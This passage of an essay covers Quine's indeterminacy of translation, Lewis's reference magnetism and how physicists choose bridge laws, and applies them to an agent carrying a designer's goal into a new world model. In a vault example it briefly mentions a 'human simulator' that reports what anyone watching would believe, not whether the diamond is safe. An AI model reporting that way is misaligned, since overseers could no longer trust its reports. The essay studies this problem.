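The speaker's answer fits both the ordinary manual and a stage manual that also changes the translation of "same". Other rivals need to change the translation of "is". If "gavagai" names the single scattered object made of all rabbits, then "That is a gavagai" becomes "That is part of the rabbit mass". Words for counting need similar changes. In the stage manual, for example, "two gavagais" becomes "stages of two animals".

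These adjustments matter to an agent that has to translate a goal. Suppose the speakers want as many gavagais as possible, and one day of a rabbit's life counts as one stage. A rabbit that lives for ten years supplies 3,650 stages, while five rabbits that each live for one year supply 1,825 in total. An agent that took only the entry for "gavagai" from the stage manual would prefer the one long-lived rabbit. If it used the whole manual, it would count animals, as the speakers do.

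### Proxy functions

A proxy function pairs each object with exactly one object, its proxy, and never gives two objects the same proxy. Using one to reinterpret a language changes the interpretation of every word at once. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, describes this kind of reinterpretation as Quine's favourite argument that reference is inscrutable, meaning that nothing settles which objects our words refer to.

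Suppose there are three rabbits, Ann, Ben and Cleo. Ann and Ben are white and Cleo is brown. Let Ben be Ann's proxy, Cleo be Ben's and Ann be Cleo's. We reinterpret each name as referring to the proxy of its usual bearer, and "white" as true of the proxies of white rabbits, which are Ben and Cleo. "Ann is white" is then about Ben and is still true. "Cleo is white" is about Ann and is still false. If we shift all the predicates in this way, every other sentence also keeps its truth value. "Same" keeps its usual meaning, because different rabbits always have different proxies.

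Reinterpretation also preserves the truth conditions of a goal stated as a whole sentence. If the goal is "Ann is warm", the reinterpreted sentence means that Ben is the proxy of a warm rabbit, which is true exactly when Ann is warm. An agent would warm the wrong rabbit only if it took the name from one translation manual and the predicate from the other. The merging bridges in the corridor are more dangerous because they change the conditions that satisfy the whole goal.

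Quine also made a larger claim about whole sentences. Two manuals might fit every disposition to speak and still translate some theoretical sentences so differently that a translation correct by one manual would be wrong by the other. One translation might even be true and the other false, so the choice of manual could change what a goal requires. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine complains that the gavagai example has "figured too centrally" in the debate, and turns instead to how observations leave the choice of physical theory open. Quine never produced two complete manuals of this kind, since writing a second one for a known language would mean repeating the whole work of translation, so we can't compare their lengths.

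### What the adjustments cost

In English, "rabbit stage" is 6 characters longer than "rabbit", and "are stages of the same animal" is 17 characters longer than "are the same". At 8 bits per character, these two entries make the stage manual 184 bits longer than a manual that uses the shorter phrases.

Suppose another community of linguists has a short word, "rab", for a rabbit stage, and says that two stages of the same animal "are kin". In their language, the stage manual's two entries are "rab" and "are kin", which total 10 characters. To state the ordinary manual, they must describe a rabbit as something like a "full sum of kin rabs". Together with "are the same", that takes 32 characters, so the ordinary manual is now 176 bits longer than the stage manual. Similarly, whether Goodman's "grue" or "green" has the shorter definition depends on the language used.

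With a proxy function f, the extra length is a fixed clause. The linguist can write the ordinary manual and add an instruction to replace every object with its proxy, so

K(deviant manual) ≤ K(ordinary manual) + K(f) + c,

where c is the length of the instructions that join the two. The clause is no longer for a dictionary of 100,000 words than for one of 100. But f also works backwards, so a linguist who started with the deviant manual could recover the ordinary one by adding a clause of about the same length. English favours the ordinary manual because its own words already refer to rabbits and not to their proxies, at least as English speakers describe them.

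### Evans on how words combine

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in the 1970s, in *Identity and Predication*, that the rival translations fail when we look at how predicates combine. Speakers might refuse to call a brown rabbit with a white foot a "white gavagai". If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", they should accept the phrase, because the foot is a white rabbit part.

The deviant manual can translate "white" as "part of a white animal". But the speakers also call a brown animal's foot white, so the manual has to translate "white" one way next to "gavagai" and another way next to "foot".

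Quine allows manuals to translate a word differently in different contexts, and one rule can cover every adjective. The manual translates an adjective A as "part of an animal that is A" when it appears next to "gavagai". The added words take 26 characters, or 208 bits, and specifying when the rule applies takes some more bits. The rule must also handle "It is white", where the linguist has to find out what "it" stands for before choosing a translation. The extra length is greater than the first two dictionary entries suggested, but it still doesn't grow with the number of adjectives.

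Evans wanted a theory of meaning to fit speakers' behaviour and also to explain how they understand combinations of words they have never heard. It explains this better if "white" has the same meaning everywhere. A defender of Quine can reply that this is a preference for the simpler theory and doesn't show that the longer one is false. Evans's argument seems strong against translations that refer to rabbit parts, at least as an account of what speakers have learned. It doesn't work against proxy functions, because a translation built with one gives each word the same meaning in every context and handles every combination correctly.

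### Choosing a manual and being right

Quine agreed that linguists should choose "rabbit". Linguists assume that a short expression probably refers to a lasting, fairly uniform thing that moves as a whole against its background. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him calling this maxim "a very sensible imposition, and I would recommend no other". It is an imposition because the linguist brings it to the language. To check whether speakers elsewhere give short names to whole objects, we would have to translate the names, and we would use the maxim to do it.

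The length of a speaker's own expressions is a matter of fact, though. Quine mentions islanders who have one short expression that covers both half-brothers and pelicans, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English has a short word for half-brothers but no equally short expression that covers both. A translator who expects every short word to match a short English word would mistranslate the islanders' expression, and the islanders' behaviour would show the mistake.

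Quine accepts that simplicity can guide our choice of translation manual, but he denies that it reveals a further fact about meaning that would make the simpler manual the correct one. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains why with the example of a speaker called Smith. For Quine, to say that Smith's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits is only to say that a correct translation scheme pairs it with our word "rabbit". If another scheme fits all the behaviour but pairs the words differently, it is correct too.

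Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, develops an opposing view, interpretationism, on which the best theory of a language fixes what its words mean. If the best theory has to be simple, then simplicity helps make a manual correct. But this requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't change with the theorist's vocabulary. Otherwise "gavagai" would mean "rabbit" for English-speaking theorists and "rabbit stage" for those who say "rab". The philosopher David Lewis hoped natural properties would provide such a measure.

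Montminy argues in *Analyticity and Translation* that Quine's own positive account of meaning implies that translation is determinate after all, although Quine's criticisms of traditional theories of meaning still hold.

### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that physicists face the same problem, since observations never force them to accept a single theory. Physicists still adopt one tentatively, and nobody infers that there are no facts about electrons, so he thought linguists should be free to do the same.

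Quine replies that the indeterminacy of translation is "parallel but additional". Suppose we accept current physics and learn every truth about nature, including the unobservable ones. If two physical theories disagree about where the electrons are, this knowledge excludes at least one of them. But two translation manuals can agree about every electron, every sound and everything that speakers would say in any situation. Quine concludes that there is no fact for the linguist to get right or wrong.

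The reply works only if the truths of nature don't already include truths about meaning, and Chomsky's side can reject that assumption. Some of those truths might be facts about the brain. For example, speakers' brains might turn out to keep track of whole animals and have nothing that corresponds to stages. Quine grants that bilinguals may have their own scheme of translation "in their nerves", but answers that another bilingual could have a different scheme and speak each language in exactly the same way. That answer seems too quick if the aim is to find out what one particular designer meant, because a fact about that designer's brain could be what the agent needs. But whoever is right about the facts, more records of the designer's speech wouldn't help choose between the translation manuals.

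### Brevity against charity

Another rule for choosing a manual is the principle of charity. Quine cites the philosopher Neil Wilson's version, in which we pick the reference that makes as many of a speaker's statements true as possible. Donald Davidson made charity a condition of interpreting anyone at all, so speakers must turn out mostly right by the interpreter's standards.

Charity can make a translation manual longer. A word-for-word manual for Spanish turns "No hay nada" into "There isn't nothing", so Spanish speakers seem to deny what they believe. A better manual adds a clause that treats "no" and "nada" as two halves of one negative. Suppose this clause takes 400 bits and the linguist has recorded 1,000 statements. If the shorter manual makes 100 of them false, listing those takes about 464 bits, so adding the clause shortens the total description. If it makes only 10 false, the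 list takes about 78 bits. Minimising the length of a two-part code then means keeping the shorter manual and treating the 10 statements as mistakes, whereas maximising truth alone would mean adding the clause.

Quine describes the same decision without counting bits. At some point the linguist stops complicating the translation manual and calls a surprising statement false. The linguist judges whether speakers are more likely to have learned the odd rule of language that would make the statement true, or to have made a mistake, such as seeing badly or believing a false rumour. A two-part code should therefore use fewer bits for a likely mistake than for an unlikely one.

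Charity can't choose between rabbits and their proxies, because both manuals make the same statements true. Davidson accepted this. Williams (2012) explains in *Davidson on reference* that, for Davidson, reference serves only to help state the conditions under which sentences are true. González Hernández (2024) writes in *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo en la formulación* that Davidson nevertheless denied that this supports Quine's ontological relativity, the view that we can say what a language refers to only relative to some other language.

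According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Lewis treated charity as one of several constraints on an interpreter. Another is that an interpretation should follow a finite and preferably simple rule, so Lewis uses brevity and charity together. Under his version of charity, the interpreter should also attribute beliefs that are reasonable given the speaker's evidence, even if they are false.

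This difference matters in the vault example, when a guard who has seen only the faked video says, "The diamond is safe." A rule that maximises truth favours the translation "As far as anyone watching can tell, the diamond is safe", which is close to what the human simulator reports. Lewis's rule doesn't count the guard's mistake against the ordinary translation, because the evidence justified the guard's belief. But it doesn't count against the deviant translation either, because the belief that translation attributes to the guard is also reasonable.

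The guard would also agree that the diamond might not be safe even though everything on the screen looks normal. The deviant translation turns this into a near-contradiction, so its manual needs an extra clause for such sentences, much as the manual for rabbit parts needed one for "white".

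## Do natural properties single out one interpretation?

Which of two translation manuals is shorter can depend on the language we write them in. David Lewis hoped that metaphysics would determine which language to use. He thought that some properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things. In his view, our words refer to these properties, or to others that we can define briefly in terms of them, unless the way we use the words favors a different interpretation. Lewis offered this as an answer to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory could be false.

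### Three objects, six interpretations

Putnam's argument starts from the view that a word refers to whatever fits what our theory says about it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a detective who supposes that one person committed several murders and calls that person Jack the Ripper. The other words in the detective's theory already have meanings, so the name refers to whoever fits the description. If every word gets its meaning this way, the intended interpretation is whichever one makes our whole theory true, and no words with already fixed meanings limit the choice.

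Imagine a world that contains only a diamond, a steel vault and a cloth bag, with the diamond in the bag. Our theory is that the diamond is in the vault, that the vault is steel, and that nothing else is in anything or made of steel. With the usual meanings, the theory is false. But we can assign the three names to the three objects in six ways, one name to each object, and for each assignment we can choose what "in" and "steel" apply to so that the whole theory is true.

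| "Diamond" | "Vault" | "Bag" | "In" applies to | "Steel" applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Vault | Bag | Diamond and vault | Vault |
| Diamond | Bag | Vault | Diamond and bag | Bag |
| Vault | Diamond | Bag | Vault and diamond | Diamond |
| Vault | Bag | Diamond | Vault and bag | Bag |
| Bag | Diamond | Vault | Bag and diamond | Diamond |
| Bag | Vault | Diamond | Bag and vault | Vault |

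In the first row, the names refer to the usual things, but "in" applies to a diamond and a vault that doesn't contain it. In the second row, "in" applies to the right pair, but "vault" refers to the bag and "steel" applies to cloth. We didn't need to know where the diamond was to fill in the table.

The same trick works for larger theories. Any consistent theory is true of some collection of objects under some interpretation. If the world has enough objects, they can take the place of the originals, so the theory is also true of the world under some interpretation. Lewis points out that this step is almost trivial, and that M. H. A. Newman used it against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

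We can also get from any row to any other by permuting the objects, which leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged, as with Quine's proxy functions. If φ is the permutation, a name that referred to a now refers to φ(a). A predicate that was true of x when f(x) = 1 is now true of x when f(φ⁻¹(x)) = 1. For a sentence that applies the predicate to the name, the two changes cancel:

f(φ⁻¹(φ(a))) = f(a).

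In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button distinguishes this permutation argument from two others Putnam gave, and defends the mathematics of all three against most of the criticism.

### "Just more theory"

One objection is that "vault" can't refer to the bag, because the vault, not the bag, causes us to say "vault". Putnam replies that this is just more theory. The objection adds a sentence to what we believe, and we can reinterpret "causes" along with all the other words so that this sentence is true as well. He would give the same reply to any other constraint.

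Lewis answers that an interpretation has to pair "vault" with the thing that actually causes us to say it, not just make a sentence about causes come out true. A sceptic can go on asking what the words in this answer refer to, and Lewis admits that nobody can win that argument. But a constraint can limit which interpretations are correct even if nobody can state it to a sceptic's satisfaction.

The distinction is easier to see in a program. If a designer adds "interpret these words in the natural way" to an agent's goal, the agent has to interpret that sentence too. If the designer instead writes a procedure that scores interpretations and discards the bad ones, the procedure works however the agent interprets the words in its goal. Lewis's answer seems right, but the designer still has to know how the procedure should score interpretations.

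### From natural properties to lengths

Lewis's own constraint, which he credits to G. H. Merrill, concerns the things that words refer to. The members of most collections have nothing in common, and Lewis holds that only a small minority of collections follow real divisions in nature. They do so to different degrees. He ranks the silver things highest, then the metal things, the green things and the grue things, with a random collection far below them all. The correct interpretation best balances making our theory true against giving our words natural referents. In the world of three objects, the usual interpretation makes our theory false, but it can still be correct because it gives "in" and "steel" natural referents.

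For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass, charge and the colour and flavour of quarks. Being a cat or a pencil is less natural because defining it in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions. Belonging to a random collection of things is less natural still, because the chain would be far longer.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, turns this into an explicit rule. Take a "canonical" language that has a predicate for each perfectly natural property, a few logical words and no other vocabulary. Measure a property by the length of its shortest definition in this language, for example by counting connectives such as "and" and "not". Having a positive charge then scores 0, and having both a positive charge and a mass of 1 kilogram scores 1. The total for an interpretation I is

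cost(I) = Σ ℓ(I(w)),

where the sum runs over all words w, I(w) is what the word refers to, and ℓ is the length of the shortest definition. Among interpretations that fit our use of the words equally well, the one with the lowest total wins. This is a description-length rule in which the canonical language takes the place of the universal machine.

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, traces the rule to Lewis's account of laws of nature, in which the laws belong to the theory that best combines simplicity with strength. Without a fixed language, anyone could define F as "is such that the whole of physics is true" and then state all of it as "Something is F". Building a machine that prints a favourite bridge when its input is 0 is the same trick. Lewis blocks it by writing every theory in the canonical language, where F must be replaced by its full definition.

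The rule also counts against permuted interpretations. If the shortest definition of steel has n symbols, the obvious definition of "takes the place of something steel" has at least n + 1. But Williams points out that a shorter definition might exist, so the rule might not select the usual interpretation. In a symmetrical universe, for example, swapping everything with its mirror twin might produce properties that are just as natural. The rule also doesn't clearly help with Quine's rabbits, since Lewis thought that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts were at most a little less natural than rabbits.

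### Words that refer to numbers

Williams's main objection uses an interpretation built from scratch. Suppose our theory is "Something is a dog, and something is not a dog." We invent the name "Fido" for a thing that is a dog and "Betsy" for a thing that is not. Then we let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" to 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0. The logician Leon Henkin showed in 1949 how to do this for any consistent theory in first-order logic. If our everyday beliefs could all be true in a world of n things, we can interpret them using only the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to.

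The length of these lists depends on what we believe, not on what matter is made of. Suppose there are 10,000 predicates and 1,000 things, so that the lists need at most about 10 million connectives. If it takes 500 connectives on average to define an ordinary predicate in terms of quarks, the usual interpretation needs 5 million and is shorter. But suppose a world looks just like ours, except that its quarks are made of smaller particles, and those of smaller ones still. If each extra layer adds 300 connectives to every definition, the usual interpretation needs 11 million, and the one that uses numbers is shorter. People in that world would talk and act exactly as we do, but the rule would select an interpretation on which their word "cat" refers to numbers.

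These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Part of Williams's point is that, without knowing them, we have no grounds for confidence that our own world isn't like this.

Measuring the length of a single program, instead of adding up separate definitions, lowers the figures on both sides. The program could define a quark once and reuse the definition, so each extra layer would add 300 connectives in total instead of 3 million. But a program could also do without the lists: given the text of our theory and the number n, it could try every assignment of numbers until one made the theory true. That would probably take a few thousand bits, and it's hard to believe that anyone could define even cats in terms of quarks in so few. So Kolmogorov complexity, which Williams mentions as one possible measure of length, seems to make the problem worse.

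One reply is that an interpretation has to do more than make our theory true. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, imagines that O'Leary says, "The beer is in the fridge," and Daniels walks to the fridge. This makes sense if Daniels wants a beer and now believes there is one in the fridge. If the sentence were about numbers, Daniels would have no reason to move.

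The reply is good, but it relies on knowing what Daniels wants and believes, so we would have to interpret minds before words. Lewis thought this was the better order, though he expected it to "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem".

Another reply is to change the canonical language, and Williams considers three ways of doing so.

- Biology and geology could have perfectly natural properties of their own. Extra layers beneath the quarks would then no longer lengthen the definition of a cat, but we would still have to define shoes and most verbs.
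- We could take comparisons of naturalness as basic and do without definitions. But then there may be no lengths to add up. Suppose interpretations A, B and C differ on "rock", "tree" and "human". If their order from most to least natural is A, B, C for the first word, B, C, A for the second and C, A, B for the third, then A beats B on two words, B beats C on two and C beats A on two.
- The canonical language could be English. It's hard to say why it should be English and not Mandarin. And if French speakers use "vert" for slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the rule would wrongly push "vert" towards meaning exactly green.

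The arbitrary choice of English matters less if the designer only wants an agent to understand the designer's own words. The problem with "vert" remains, because a bridge that favours English words could still match a familiar concept to a slightly different one in the new model.

### Did Lewis hold this view?

In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) argues that Lewis was only showing how someone who shared Putnam's assumptions could escape the paradox. In Lewis's own theory, conventions govern whole sentences. For instance, English speakers try to say "It's raining" only when it's raining. Single words can have any values that give the sentences the right truth conditions, and Lewis didn't mind if several sets of values would do. The later *Lewis on magnetism* asks why anyone would want those values to be natural rather than, say, easy for linguists to work with.

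Schwarz finds a limited role for naturalness in Lewis's account of belief and desire. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour and everything she has ever seen fit a desire for ordinary soup, but they also fit a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis attributes the more natural desire to her. But Schwarz notes that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of soup, so to rule out a desire for mud we also have to assume that people don't usually want it. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought observers need.

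Weatherson agrees that Lewis never held the simple rule, but gives naturalness a larger role. On this reading, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, and so affects interpretation through Lewis's version of charity. Weatherson also separates two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. The metaphysical kind concerns real similarity and the laws of nature, while the epistemic kind concerns which properties we can reasonably generalise from a few cases. Green is natural in the epistemic sense but not very natural in the metaphysical one. Being an electron is metaphysically natural, but Weatherson doubts that we could generalise about electrons without already knowing that the property is natural.

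Weatherson argues that interpretation depends on the epistemic kind of naturalness. If so, the length of a definition in terms of physics measures the wrong thing. The simple rule would still help us work out what a colour word means when we already understand most of the language.

### Natural meanings for logical words

The canonical language also needs logical words, and which ones it has affects description lengths. "A or B" has one connective, but if the language has only "and" and "not", it becomes "not (not A and not B)", which has four. The philosopher Theodore Sider extends naturalness to logical words, which would let metaphysics settle this choice too. Sider asks why "everything" means everything, rather than something that behaves the same way in every sentence used so far but differently in some new ones.

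Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, defends Sider's extension with two new constructions. The first changes the meaning of "there is" only when it is applied to one property that our language can't express. In that case, it yields an arbitrary claim, such as that monkeys fly. None of our sentences can mention the property, so they all keep their truth conditions. Our predicates also keep their meanings, so a rule that scores only predicates gives both interpretations the same score.

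Sud's second construction changes the meaning of a predicate as well as the logical words. This avoids the reply that a logical word's meaning is just its role in reasoning, which hasn't changed. Sud takes a predicate that nothing could satisfy, perhaps "unicorn", assigns it a perfectly natural property that no actual thing could have, and adjusts the logical words so that every sentence keeps its truth conditions. The new meaning of "unicorn" is at least as natural as the old one, so natural predicates alone don't even settle what predicates mean. Sud concludes that anyone who accepts natural predicates to answer Putnam should accept natural logical meanings too.

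The altered "there is" would do no harm to a goal written in the agent's current language. But if the agent adopted a new model with a word for the missing property, sentences that combined that word with the altered "there is" would be misinterpreted.

### What a designer could do with the doctrine

Lewis gives examples of perfectly natural properties and leaves it to physicists to complete the list. Tim Button and Jared Warren have asked how we could ever find out which properties are natural, a challenge that *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) takes seriously. Lewis can reply that words refer to natural properties whether or not anyone can list them. That helps a theory of reference, but a designer who wants to compute a score needs the list, along with definitions of other properties in terms of those on it. Williams admits to having no idea what a microphysical definition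 of shoes or string would look like.

For some goals, a short list may be enough. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, so a designer could write the earlier definition of diamond in a handful of physical terms. This is much harder for a gardening robot whose goal is to remove weeds. Weeds are just the plants a gardener doesn't want, and a strong preference for natural categories might lead the robot to remove a whole botanical family, including some of the crops. Lewis allows a word's use to outweigh naturalness but says it is vague how much weight each gets, so the designer would have to set the weights.

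The list of natural properties also belongs to a world model. If it includes quarks and the agent later adopts a theory without them, the list itself needs a bridge to the new theory. The designer could instead tell the agent to treat the properties in its newest model's laws as natural. But physicists can often write the same laws with different basic quantities, so two agents that make identical predictions could disagree about which definition is shortest.

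## How do scientists choose the laws that connect two theories?

Physicists often have two theories that describe the same things in different terms. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. The kinetic theory of gases describes it as molecules that obey Newton's laws, and has no term for temperature. To connect the two, physicists had to decide which property of the molecules temperature corresponds to. In this example, thermodynamics is the old model, kinetic theory is the new one, and the law connecting them is the bridge. We can therefore check whether description length influenced their choice.

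### Deriving one theory from another

In the 1940s the philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that reducing an old theory to a new one means deducing the old theory's laws from the new theory's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives his two conditions. First, "bridge laws" must connect any terms found only in the old theory to terms in the new one. Second, the old laws must follow logically from the new laws, the bridge laws and some auxiliary assumptions.

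Scientists often cannot strictly deduce one theory's laws from another's. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory the acceleration grows as the body approaches the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of 100 metres, it grows by about 3 parts in 100,000. Galileo's law therefore contradicts Newton's theory and cannot be deduced from it.

Kenneth Schaffner's 1967 remedy was to derive a corrected version of the old theory. This version must closely resemble the original, predict better in almost all cases, and explain why the original worked as well as it did. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (*Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, 2010) defend a model of this kind. They argue that its supposed difficulties either are not real problems or are substantive philosophical questions that don't refute it.

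### Temperature and moving molecules

Nagel's central example, according to *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018), was the ideal gas law. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, goes through the derivation. Suppose N molecules of mass m bounce elastically off the walls of a container of volume V. A faster molecule hits a wall both harder and more often, so the pressure depends on the square of the speed towards the wall:

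p = (mN/V)⟨vₓ²⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all the molecules. If no direction is special, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩. A molecule's kinetic energy E is mv²/2, so

pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

The gas law is pV = NkT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Both equations hold if

⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT.

At 300 kelvin, near room temperature, the average molecule has about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

On its own this argument is circular, because we used the gas law to find the bridge law that lets us derive the gas law. Tešić, following a textbook by Richard Feynman, gives an independent reason to link temperature to mean kinetic energy. If a frictionless piston separates two gases, it moves until their pressures are equal. Their mean kinetic energies can still differ at that point, because a thin gas of energetic molecules can exert the same pressure as a dense gas of less energetic ones. But uneven impacts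 keep the piston jiggling, which passes energy from one gas to the other until their mean kinetic energies are equal. According to thermodynamics, two bodies in lasting contact must reach the same temperature, so mean kinetic energy behaves as temperature should.

This also excludes some rivals. A bridge law that equated temperature with a fixed multiple of the atoms' mean square speed would work in a tank of pure helium, but it would fail once argon was added. Argon atoms are ten times as heavy as helium atoms, so when the two gases reach equilibrium and have the same temperature, the helium has ten times the mean square speed. Nitrogen excludes a law based on total kinetic energy. Its molecules rotate as well as travel, and at room temperature their total kinetic energy averages (5/2)kT, compared with (3/2)kT for helium, so the bridge law must count only the energy of travel.

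Other rival bridge laws remain. In any dilute gas at equilibrium, the most probable kinetic energy is kT/2, exactly one third of the mean. We could therefore say that temperature is 2/k times the most probable kinetic energy, and this would be correct for the same gases as the law based on the mean. The two laws disagree only about gases that aren't in equilibrium, for which thermodynamics defines no temperature.

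### Convention, evidence and identity

Convention settles part of the choice. If we measured hotness by θ = T², the gas law would become pV = Nk√θ and every prediction would stay the same. Since 2019 the definition of the kelvin has fixed the value of k. But no convention can give helium and argon equal mean square speeds at equilibrium. Nagel held that the bridge laws in any non-trivial reduction are hypotheses that evidence can support or refute, and the piston argument fits that view.

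Evidence can show that temperature and mean kinetic energy always go together, but not that they are the same thing. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart faced the same problem with sensations and brain processes. *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* explains that Smart thought rival theories about how the two are related make no competing predictions, so we should judge them by virtues such as simplicity.

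Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, argue that we should accept identities such as "heat is molecular motion" because they give us better explanations. If heat is molecular motion and boiling is another molecular process, physics explains how heating causes boiling. If heat and boiling merely accompany those processes, physics explains only how something that accompanies heating causes something that accompanies boiling.

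Jaegwon Kim, another philosopher, objected that the identities explain nothing and are only rules for rewriting. Once physics has explained the molecular process, the identity lets us describe the same result as "boiling", but it adds no explanation that would give us a reason to believe the identity. Kim seems right about the derivations, though a theory with fewer unexplained correlations may still be preferable. Either way, the argument helps us choose between identity and mere correlation only after we have picked a molecular quantity. Identifying temperature with the scaled most probable energy would remove just as many correlations as identifying it with the scaled mean.

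The economy in this argument also has little to do with program length. A program that treats temperature as a separate quantity, set by a law to equal 2⟨E⟩/3k, needs much the same line of code as one that defines temperature as 2⟨E⟩/3k.

In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue, in reply to Block and Stalnaker, that reductive explanation does require an analysis of the old concept. In their view, someone who understood "temperature" and knew enough about the molecules could work out what it corresponds to. The meaning of the old term would then determine the bridge, as a designer would want. But people who used thermometers before kinetic theory had no reason to prefer a mean to a most probable value, so their concept may not settle every case.

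### Coherence with other theories

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues defend a model of reduction in which bridge laws need only state correlations. Tešić reports that reduction in this model mainly aims for consistency and confirmation, while having fewer kinds of thing is "perhaps nice to have". *Confirmation and reduction* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2011) uses probability theory to show that after a reduction, evidence for either theory also supports the other.

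Van Basshuysen (2014), in *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence*, applies several measures of how well two theories fit together. One is the probability that both are true divided by the product of their separate probabilities, so two independent theories score 1. Suppose kinetic theory has a probability of 0.5 and implies the corrected gas law, which has a probability of 0.2 if kinetic theory is false. Suppose also that the old gas law has a probability of 0.9 if the corrected one is true and 0.3 if not. The old law then has a probability of 0.66 overall and 0.9 given kinetic theory, so the score rises from 1 to 0.9/0.66, or about 1.36. The score rises whenever the corrected law makes the old one more probable.

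The calculation doesn't depend on what the bridge law says or how long it is. Van Basshuysen assumes that the law states a perfect correlation, so the mean energy and the most probable energy would get the same score.

The coherence requirement rules out more bridge laws when the same law has to work for several theories. According to quantum theory, the conduction electrons in copper have a mean kinetic energy of about 4.2 electronvolts even at room temperature. The gas bridge law would give them a temperature of about 32,000 kelvin, and the rival law based on the most probable energy would give an even higher one. Needham argues that even the temperature of a gas can't be reduced to average molecular kinetic energy once the reducing theory includes all the conditions it needs.

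A natural bridge law can obstruct a reduction. In thermodynamics, boiling occurs where a function called the free energy stops being smooth. In statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from the probabilities of its microscopic states, the free energy of a finite number of molecules is normally smooth. If we use the same definition of boiling there, it follows that the water in a kettle never boils, because it has finitely many molecules. Bangu (2011), in *On the Role of Bridge Laws in Intertheoretic Relations*, discusses phase transitions as a case where bridge laws seem to help block the reduction.

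### Two definitions of entropy

A more general bridge law defines temperature by how entropy S changes with energy: 1/T = ∂S/∂E. Physicists must then define entropy in terms of microscopic states, and there are two competing definitions. Boltzmann's entropy is S = k ln ω, where ω is the number of states in a narrow range around the system's energy. Gibbs's is S = k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of states at or below that energy.

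The choice between Gibbs's and Boltzmann's definitions of temperature hardly matters for ordinary large systems. Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, compare the two for an ideal gas of N atoms in three dimensions. The energy of the gas is (3N/2)kT if T is Gibbs's temperature and (3N/2 − 1)kT if T is Boltzmann's. For a mole of gas, the two temperatures differ by about one part in 10²⁴.

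They disagree sharply when a system's energy has an upper limit. For example, consider a system of ten atomic spins, each of which has no energy when it points down and one unit when it points up. There are 45 ways for exactly two to point up and 120 ways for exactly three. The table gives temperatures in units of an up spin's energy divided by k.

| Change | ω | Ω | Boltzmann temperature | Gibbs temperature |
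|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 spins up to 3 | 45 to 120 | 56 to 176 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| From 7 spins up to 8 | 120 to 45 | 968 to 1,013 | −1.0 | 22 |

When most spins point up, adding energy leaves fewer arrangements, so ω falls and Boltzmann's temperature is negative, but Ω can only grow, so Gibbs's temperature stays positive. With 1,000 spins, a quarter of them up, the two temperatures differ by only about 0.25%. Once most spins point up, the temperatures disagree however many spins there are.

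Physicists have reported negative temperatures since 1951, when Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced them in nuclear spins. In a 2014 *Nature Physics* paper, Dunkel and Hilbert argue that these results come from using the wrong definition of entropy. They require the pressure calculated from the entropy to equal the mechanical pressure. For a single quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length L, Gibbs's entropy gives the correct pressure, 2E/L, while Boltzmann's gives −2E/L. They also prove that Gibbs's temperature exactly satisfies the equipartition theorem, the source of the (3/2)kT relation, for ordinary classical systems of any size.

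Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, judge definitions of temperature mainly by heat flow. Two bodies that exchange energy settle where their combined number of states is greatest, and at that point their Boltzmann temperatures are equal, but their Gibbs temperatures can differ. If we put spins that mostly point up in contact with a gas at the same Gibbs temperature, energy flows from the spins to the gas. Frenkel and Warren set aside the single particle in a box because they don't expect thermodynamics to apply to such small systems, and they prove that Boltzmann's entropy passes the pressure test in the limit of large ones. Dunkel and Hilbert had already rejected this defence, likening it to replacing the Schrödinger equation with a theory that gets hydrogen wrong but is claimed to do better for larger systems.

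In *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"* (2014), Schneider and colleagues add that Gibbs's entropy depends on states the system can't reach at its energy. If all ten spins point up, they have only one possible arrangement, yet Gibbs's entropy is at its maximum. A disturbance that mixes the spins would lower it, although the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow an isolated system's entropy to fall. On the second law, Dunkel and Hilbert reply that both entropies stay constant while the energy and other controls are fixed, but this doesn't cover a disturbance that changes the energy. *Critique of the Gibbs volume entropy and its implication* (2015) also favours Boltzmann's temperature, because in a calculation for two-level systems that temperature correctly predicts the direction of heat flow. *Boltzmann vs Gibbs* (2015) cites replies by Dunkel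 and Hilbert to both sets of critics.

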